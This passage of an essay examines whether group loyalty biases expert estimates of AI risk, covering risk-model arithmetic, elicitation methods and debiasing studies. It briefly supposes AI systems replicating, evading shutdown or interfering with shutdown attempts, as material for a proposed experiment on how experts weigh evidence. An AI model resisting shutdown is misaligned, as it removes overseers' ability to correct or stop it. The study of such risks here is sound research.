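The design cannot separate the effect of belonging to a camp from the effects of profession and recruitment, because the camps also differed in both. Rosenberg and colleagues found the concerned participants by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project and was a major funder of AI safety research, and then searching more widely among safety researchers and the effective altruism community. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters whose low estimates and careful explanations had stood out in the tournament. A difference between the groups could therefore come from loyalty to a camp, from what safety researchers know, from how superforecasters usually reason, or from whom Open Philanthropy's staff recommended.

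The sceptics also wrote more, met deadlines more often and spent more than twice as long on the project, which the researchers suggest may reflect a difference in personality. Eleven people on each side are too few to adjust for all these differences. A better comparison would include superforecasters who are worried about AI and safety researchers who are not. It could help researchers distinguish between the explanations by showing whether people's estimates follow their profession or their friends' views.

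### Motives for both sides

In forum discussions of AI risk, some people object that anyone can invent a motive for either side. Critics say that safety researchers' careers depend on the danger. But superforecasters have built their reputations by expecting less change than others predict, and would lose something if that habit failed on such an important question. Because either group could have a motive for being wrong, pointing to a motive does not establish which group is wrong or whether loyalty has distorted either estimate.

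The objection also applies to the few changes that did occur. Three of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had started to listen to people like them. That reason flatters their camp, so they could have been protecting it even though they moved towards the sceptics. If they had raised their estimates instead, a critic could have said that the camp needed the danger to grow.

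An explanation based on loyalty is useful only if it predicts something that honest disagreement does not. The cruxes allow one such test, because participants wrote down how they would respond before they knew the answers. If no evaluator finds by the end of 2030 that models can replicate and evade shutdown, Yael should lower her estimate from 23% to about 19%, according to her own figures. If she stays at 23% without pointing to other evidence, she will have updated too little by her own standard, as many of Tetlock's political experts did. That would be a sign of myside bias. Attributing the bias to her group would also require knowing what her colleagues had concluded by then and whether she would have changed her estimate if they had changed theirs.

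## Risk-model arithmetic and tests of remedies

A risk model multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a scenario, so small disagreements about each step can become a large disagreement about the overall probability. The figures in the following example are invented.

### A six-step illustration

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and a neutral reading of the evidence gives each one a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The overall probability is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Now suppose one camp leans slightly towards alarm and another slightly towards reassurance. Each lean can be measured as a shift in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Raising the log-odds by 0.5 turns 50% into 62.2%, and lowering them by 0.5 turns it into 37.8%.

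**Alarmed camp: 0.622⁶ ≈ 5.8%**

**Reassured camp: 0.378⁶ ≈ 0.29%**

On each step, the alarmed camp's probability is about 62% and the reassured camp's is about 38%, a ratio of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Few reviewers would object to either figure for a step that nobody can measure, but over six steps the combined probabilities differ by a factor of e³, or about 20.

The lean matters because it goes in the same direction at every step. An expert who is 0.5 too high on three steps and 0.5 too low on the other three gets 1.3%, close to the neutral answer.

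The organiser of a panel drawn from both camps has to decide how many members to take from each and how to combine their answers.

| Panel | Average of the experts' totals | Average at each step, then multiply | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% alarmed, 20% reassured | 4.7% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Half and half | 3.1% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 20% alarmed, 80% reassured | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.29% |

The median depends most on who is invited, because it is the majority camp's answer. The average of the experts' totals depends on this least, but it is biased upwards. For a balanced panel whose leans are equal and opposite, the average is 3.1%, about twice the neutral figure, because the alarmed camp's total is much larger than the other camp's.

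The same leans also produce a larger gap when the steps are less likely. If each step had a neutral probability of 90%, the totals would differ by a factor of less than 2. At 10%, the factor would be over 200.

Honest differences in prior beliefs would produce the same figures as loyalty, so the arithmetic cannot show why the camps differ. It shows only how little bias or honest disagreement per step can produce a large gap. A 200-fold gap, roughly the one between the two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, would require the camps to assign probabilities of 71% and 29% to each of six such steps.

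### How one AI risk model chose its experts

In practice, organisers have less control over a panel's make-up than the illustration assumes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in which criminals or governments use AI. They asked human experts about one of these, a ransomware attack on a small company. The model divides an attack into tactics, such as getting into the network and moving through it. The experts estimated conditional probabilities of success for these tactics, the number of attackers, their attempts per year and the damage per successful attack.

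The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had an established record or had taken part in similar studies. Nine accepted, and the researchers describe them as a convenience sample. Each had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after an online discussion led by superforecasters. This workload may put off people who think the exercise is misguided, although lack of time is a simpler reason to decline.

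The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also differed more when they had to imagine an AI that could solve harder tasks. Some of this may be because probabilities are capped at 100% and the number of attackers is not.

The researchers also compared each expert's stated uncertainty with how far that expert's answers were from the group average. An expert who disagrees with eight well-informed colleagues has some reason to be less certain, so the two measures should rise together. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. This could reflect stubbornness or private knowledge. Other odd answers were probably mistakes. One expert estimated that criminals with AI would score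 only a third of the figure given for criminals without it, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

The researchers gave every expert equal weight. Their simulation draws one expert at a time and uses all of that person's answers, which resembles averaging the totals in the illustration. This is a sound choice because it preserves an expert's consistent lean, which averaging at each step would partly hide. But it cannot correct for the absence of experts who declined the invitation.

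An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of how far experts differ on a single step. The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom seven answered every question. They told the experts that a crime group without AI had a 25% chance of developing and installing malware, and asked how much various AI systems would help. For an AI that could solve the hardest tasks on a hacking benchmark, they summarise the estimates as 40% to 65%. These figures are about one unit of log-odds apart, the same distance as between the two camps in the illustration. The researchers report that opinions diverged widely. They also excluded two experts who had misread the question, so an organiser who suspects bias should first check that everyone has answered the same question.

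Cybersecurity has records of past attacks, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that there have been practically no sophisticated modern attacks with biological weapons, so experts have to reason about events that have not happened. It recommends that panels include specialists in biosecurity, biological weapons and defence against them. This is sensible and would broaden a panel's knowledge, but all three kinds of specialist could still share an outlook on AI.

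The shortage of suitable people makes a balanced panel harder to assemble. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists. They thought that good estimates require deep knowledge of a field and enough familiarity with AI, and that few people have both. If an organiser has only a dozen candidates, the panel's make-up may depend on who is available.

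### Making evidence easier to read

Several experiments have tried to reduce bias by presenting evidence more clearly. Gustafsson and colleagues showed British adults the table about Muslim prayer rooms and extremism twice. The first time, people saw only the number of towns where support for extremism rose or fell. The second time, one experiment added a written explanation of how to calculate the answer, and another, with 1,004 people, added percentages beside the raw numbers.

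The table below shows how many percentage points more accurate people were when the correct answer suited their ideology than when it did not. The figures for the second look at the written explanation are calculated from the researchers' combined averages for both looks.

| Help at the second look | Group | First look | Second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | More authoritarian | 23 | 9 |
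| Written explanation | Less authoritarian | 18 | 14 |
| Percentages in the table | More authoritarian | 33 | 2 |
| Percentages in the table | Less authoritarian | 19 | 13 |

Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that percentages substantially reduced the bias and that the explanation reduced it only slightly. But the less authoritarian group improved about as much with either kind of help, so the advantage of percentages came from the more authoritarian group. Each combination of group and correct answer had only about 40 people, so each gap has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Nobody saw the table twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try. Percentages are promising, but their advantage over the explanation is less certain than it looks.

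The written explanation contained the same percentages in the middle of a paragraph of arithmetic. Many people probably did not read it. If so, a remedy should require as little effort as possible from the person it is meant to help.

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* reports a less encouraging result. Shuyuan Yu and John Opfer gave 1,000 American adults the skin-cream or the gun-control problem, either as a table or as two lines of equal length, each shaded to show the proportion of good and bad outcomes. Accuracy was 56% with the lines and 43% with the table. The "75 percent greater accuracy" in the abstract refers to the odds of a correct answer, and the difference in accuracy was 13 percentage points. The lines helped as much with skin cream as with guns, and there was no sign that they reduced the effect of politics.

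Gustafsson and colleagues also describe an experiment on uncertain forecasts, which are closer to what AI risk panels produce. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues told people that a law would reduce sexual assaults by somewhere between 500 and 9,000. When the law allowed concealed guns, people in favour of gun rights tended to think the higher figures more likely, and people less in favour tended to think the lower ones more likely. The difference was much smaller when a chart showed that the middle of the range was most likely. If an AI risk panel publishes only a lowest and a highest estimate, readers can likewise treat the end they prefer as more likely.

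These remedies correct errors that come from not doing the arithmetic, and AI experts seldom make those. They more often disagree about what a result means, such as whether a model that misbehaves in a test would do so in ordinary use, and a table of percentages can't settle that. The closest equivalent to these remedies would be for evaluators to work out, before anyone sees the results, how much each possible result should count.

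### Research, tournaments and open-mindedness

Another approach is to ask people to think harder before they answer. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested this in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (2020). They had 746 people, mostly British, research online for ten minutes before seeing a table about skin cream or a strict immigration policy. Half searched however they liked, and the rest used a website that links articles to rebuttals.

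The website made no detectable difference, and participants chose the right answer only 43% of the time overall. Politics still affected their answers about immigration. But every group did the research, so the experiment cannot show whether ten minutes of reading helps. It also had fewer than half of the 1,600 participants planned, and the website did not work for some of them. Participants researched medicine or immigration in general before they saw any figures, which would not help someone who misreads a table.

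More specific instructions may work better. Connor and colleagues mention a study in which numerate people committed the conjunction fallacy less often when they had to give reasons for both the wrong answer and the right one. An organiser could ask each expert to write down the best argument for an estimate ten times higher than their own and the best argument for one ten times lower. However, the study tested a reasoning error unrelated to group identity, and the participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already knew the other side's arguments well.

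Connor and colleagues are also sceptical of self-affirmation, in which people first reflect on something they value about themselves so that unwelcome evidence feels less threatening. Kahan and his co-authors had suggested it as a remedy, but it grew out of research that has replicated poorly. Connor and colleagues prefer the idea of encouraging people to see themselves as accurate and reasonable, so that careless thinking threatens their identity.

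Members of a forecasting tournament community gain respect by being right. In *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2019), Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes reported that tournament participants came to hold more moderate opinions on policy and attributed more moderate opinions to their opponents. This is some of the best evidence that a practical exercise can reduce political division.

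Moderation may not be what a risk modeller needs. If the true chance of a disaster is 20%, an expert who moves from 20% to 5% has become more moderate but less accurate. Opinions on policy also differ from probabilities, and someone can soften her view of a tax without changing how she reads the evidence about it. In the 2022 tournament, neither side changed its estimates of AI risk much.

Selecting open-minded experts might be a more direct remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Psychologists measure actively open-minded thinking with a questionnaire about whether people should look for evidence against their own beliefs and be willing to change their minds. Forecasters with higher scores tended to be more accurate in Tetlock's tournaments. But Kahan and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that Americans with higher scores were more divided along political lines over human-caused climate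 change. Neil Stenhouse and colleagues did not find this pattern in a 2018 study. All of this research compares people who already differ in open-mindedness, so it does not show that teaching it would change anyone's estimates. The questionnaire also measures what people think good reasoning is, and members of every AI camp would probably endorse open-mindedness.

### Elicitation methods

Most methods for improving expert judgement in elicitation are designed to deal with overconfidence and careless estimates. Researchers have rarely tested whether they also reduce bias from group loyalty.

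| Method | What researchers have tested | Tested against group bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the lowest, highest and best estimates, then for confidence in the range | Overconfidence | No |
| Weighting experts by their answers to test questions | Accuracy and overconfidence | No |
| Independent estimates, discussion and revision | Accuracy | No |
| Reporting each camp's estimate separately | Little | No, but it makes differences visible |
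| Adversarial collaboration | Whether opponents change their minds | Partly, without isolating loyalty |

Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so the organiser in Murray and colleagues' studies asks for the lowest and highest plausible values and then asks how likely the truth is to lie between them. An expert who is biased towards her camp's view may follow this procedure well and still give a wide range centred on the wrong figure.

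A more ambitious method, associated with the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights experts by how they answer test questions. The organiser asks questions from the experts' field whose answers are already known or soon will be. Experts count for more if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they said they would, without being too wide to be useful.

Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions could reduce group bias if experts loyal to their camp also did badly on the test, but there is little reason to expect this. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on settled questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk, so weighting by accuracy would have left the gap between the camps about the same. Questions about AI benchmarks would have favoured the more worried experts, while questions about carbon capture would not. An organiser can therefore affect a panel's result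 almost as much by choosing the test questions as by choosing the members.

The Delphi method instead has experts revise their judgments in rounds. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s. Between rounds, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where the experts agree and disagree. Three rounds usually take three or four months, and the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

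Anonymity should help an expert who privately doubts her camp's position, because she can say so without losing friends, but it does nothing for an expert who sincerely holds that position. Letting members revise their estimates can even make a lopsided panel worse. If eight of ten members belong to one camp, the other two will see from the summary that they are outliers, and they might reasonably move towards the majority. The final estimates would then be closer together, but centred nearer the majority's view.

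In the IDEA protocol, the version of Delphi that Murray and colleagues used, discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, not to produce consensus. In the pilot, the researchers put people from the same organisation into different discussion groups. This takes little effort, and people probably find it easier to disagree with a stranger than with a colleague. But the organisers knew who worked where, and a camp often extends across many organisations, so separating colleagues may not separate members of the same camp.

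In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes after several rounds of revision, although their median ratings of expected harm were close together. The paper suggests adversarial collaboration for disagreements that this method could not resolve.

It also suggests re-weighting the sample to make it more representative. In the illustration, an organiser with an 80/20 panel could count each member of the smaller camp four times and report 3.1% instead of 4.7%. But re-weighting requires knowing the true size of each camp, and nobody has a reliable count. Even if half of all AI researchers were alarmed, the true risk would not necessarily be halfway between the two camps' estimates.

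### Language models as stand-in experts

Some researchers now ask language models for the estimates, because human experts are scarce and expensive. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues gave a model five expert personas. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts therefore expected a much larger increase in total risk from AI than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

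Language models' risk estimates also vary less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the models' estimates with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 70%, while the models' ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' average was 10.2%, and their answers usually gave loss of control of AI as the main cause.

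A language model has no colleagues whose respect it could lose, but it may still be biased because it learned from text that people in the camps wrote. Those who write most about extinction are probably not a representative sample. Different models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is not like agreement between independent experts. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the systems making the estimates are of the same kind as the systems being assessed. Language models could be useful for checking arithmetic or listing overlooked arguments, but there is no good evidence that they remove a camp's bias.

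### Reporting by camp

The simplest response to a lopsided panel is to publish each camp's estimate separately. Reporting "5.8% and 0.29%" tells readers more than reporting "3.1%", a figure that neither camp believes. The separate figures would also stay about the same if the panel replaced members of one camp with members of the other, whereas the average would change.

Jackson and colleagues similarly argue for building several risk models instead of one. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, we can be more confident in those answers, and if they disagree, the disagreement shows which assumptions matter. They add that two models can disagree about the amount of harm and still rank safety measures in the same order.

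In the illustration, a safeguard that halves the chance of one step halves both camps' totals, from 5.8% to 2.9% and from 0.29% to about 0.15%. The camps could agree that it is better than a safeguard that reduces the chance of the same step by a tenth. They might still disagree about whether to pay for it, because the alarmed camp expects it to prevent about twenty times as much harm. If a regulator banned any system with a risk above 1%, the alarmed camp would conclude that the system was banned, and the other camp that it was allowed.

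Reporting estimates by camp is difficult because organisers have to decide who belongs in each, and many experts belong to none. Organisers should also ask about outlook only after collecting the estimates, as Kahan and colleagues did with the judges. Alternatively, they could publish every anonymous estimate so readers can see whether they cluster. Both approaches keep an average from hiding disagreement, though neither corrects bias.

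### An experiment with AI experts

None of these methods measures how much of an expert's estimate comes from her group. An experiment to measure this should keep the result the same and change what it means for her camp, as in the geoengineering study. If the experiment instead randomised which camp's position the result favours, experts' honest expectations would affect their ratings too.

An experimenter could write a short report of a test in which an AI system interfered with attempts to shut it down in 12 of 200 trials. Before and after reading the report, each expert would estimate the chance that a second laboratory repeating the test will find the same behaviour. The two estimates give the expert's likelihood ratio for the report.

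Before the report, each expert would read a paragraph on what to do if AI systems turn out to resist shutdown often. Half of the experts, chosen at random, would read about a licensing system that could halt the training of new models. The other half would read about a fast-growing monitoring software industry that would let companies keep building. Neither version would include information on how often AI systems resist shutdown. The experimenter would first check, with other members of each camp, that the worried camp prefers the licensing conclusion and the unworried camp the monitoring one. A survey some weeks earlier would record each expert's camp, to avoid reminding them of their loyalties during the experiment.

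The table gives invented average likelihood ratios for the report.

| | Licensing paragraph | Monitoring paragraph | Licensing ÷ monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried camp | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Unworried camp | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.75 |

The worried camp gives the report more weight in both columns, but that difference could come from prior beliefs, so the experiment would leave it out. The important result is that the paragraph moves the camps in opposite directions. If it simply made the danger sound more serious, it should move both the same way. Dividing 1.5 by 0.75 gives 2, and the square root of 2 is about 1.4, so on average each camp gives the same report about 1.4 times as much weight when accepting it suits the camp.

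To apply this figure to the six-step model, suppose the experts read one such report on each step, with every report welcome to the same camp and unwelcome to the other. If each step's probability is near 50%, a loyalty effect of this size would make the camps' totals differ by a factor of nearly 3. That would matter to a regulator, but it is far below the factor of 20 in the illustration or the factor of 200 between the two sides in 2023. If a real experiment found a similar effect, most of the disagreement would have to come from other causes, unless loyalty had also shaped the beliefs the experts already held.

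The experiment would need about 65 experts in each of the four groups, or 260 in all, to detect an effect of this size four times out of five. This assumes that individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 on the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is only a guess. Field's survey had 111 respondents, of whom about eight were safety researchers. Giving each expert several reports on different subjects would reduce the number needed, but experts might then notice the purpose of the paragraphs.

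An effect would still not prove identity protection, because an expert may want licensing for her own reasons and judge the report accordingly. To separate the two, the experimenter could choose a policy on which a camp is divided and vary which respected member of the camp the paragraph quotes in support. If experts then weighed the evidence differently depending on who was quoted, their own policy preferences alone could not explain the difference. The quotation would have to concern only the policy, because a respected colleague's view of the evidence is itself a reason to share that view.

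A second laboratory could repeat the shutdown test so that the experts' estimates could be scored. Scoring the estimates would show whether loyalty made them less accurate and would give the experts a reason to take the question seriously.

The same design could test remedies. Half of the experts might answer anonymously and half under their own names, or half might state in advance how much weight each possible result deserves. A remedy reduces group bias if it brings the factor of 1.4 closer to 1. Narrower ranges or closer agreement among the panel would not be enough to show this.
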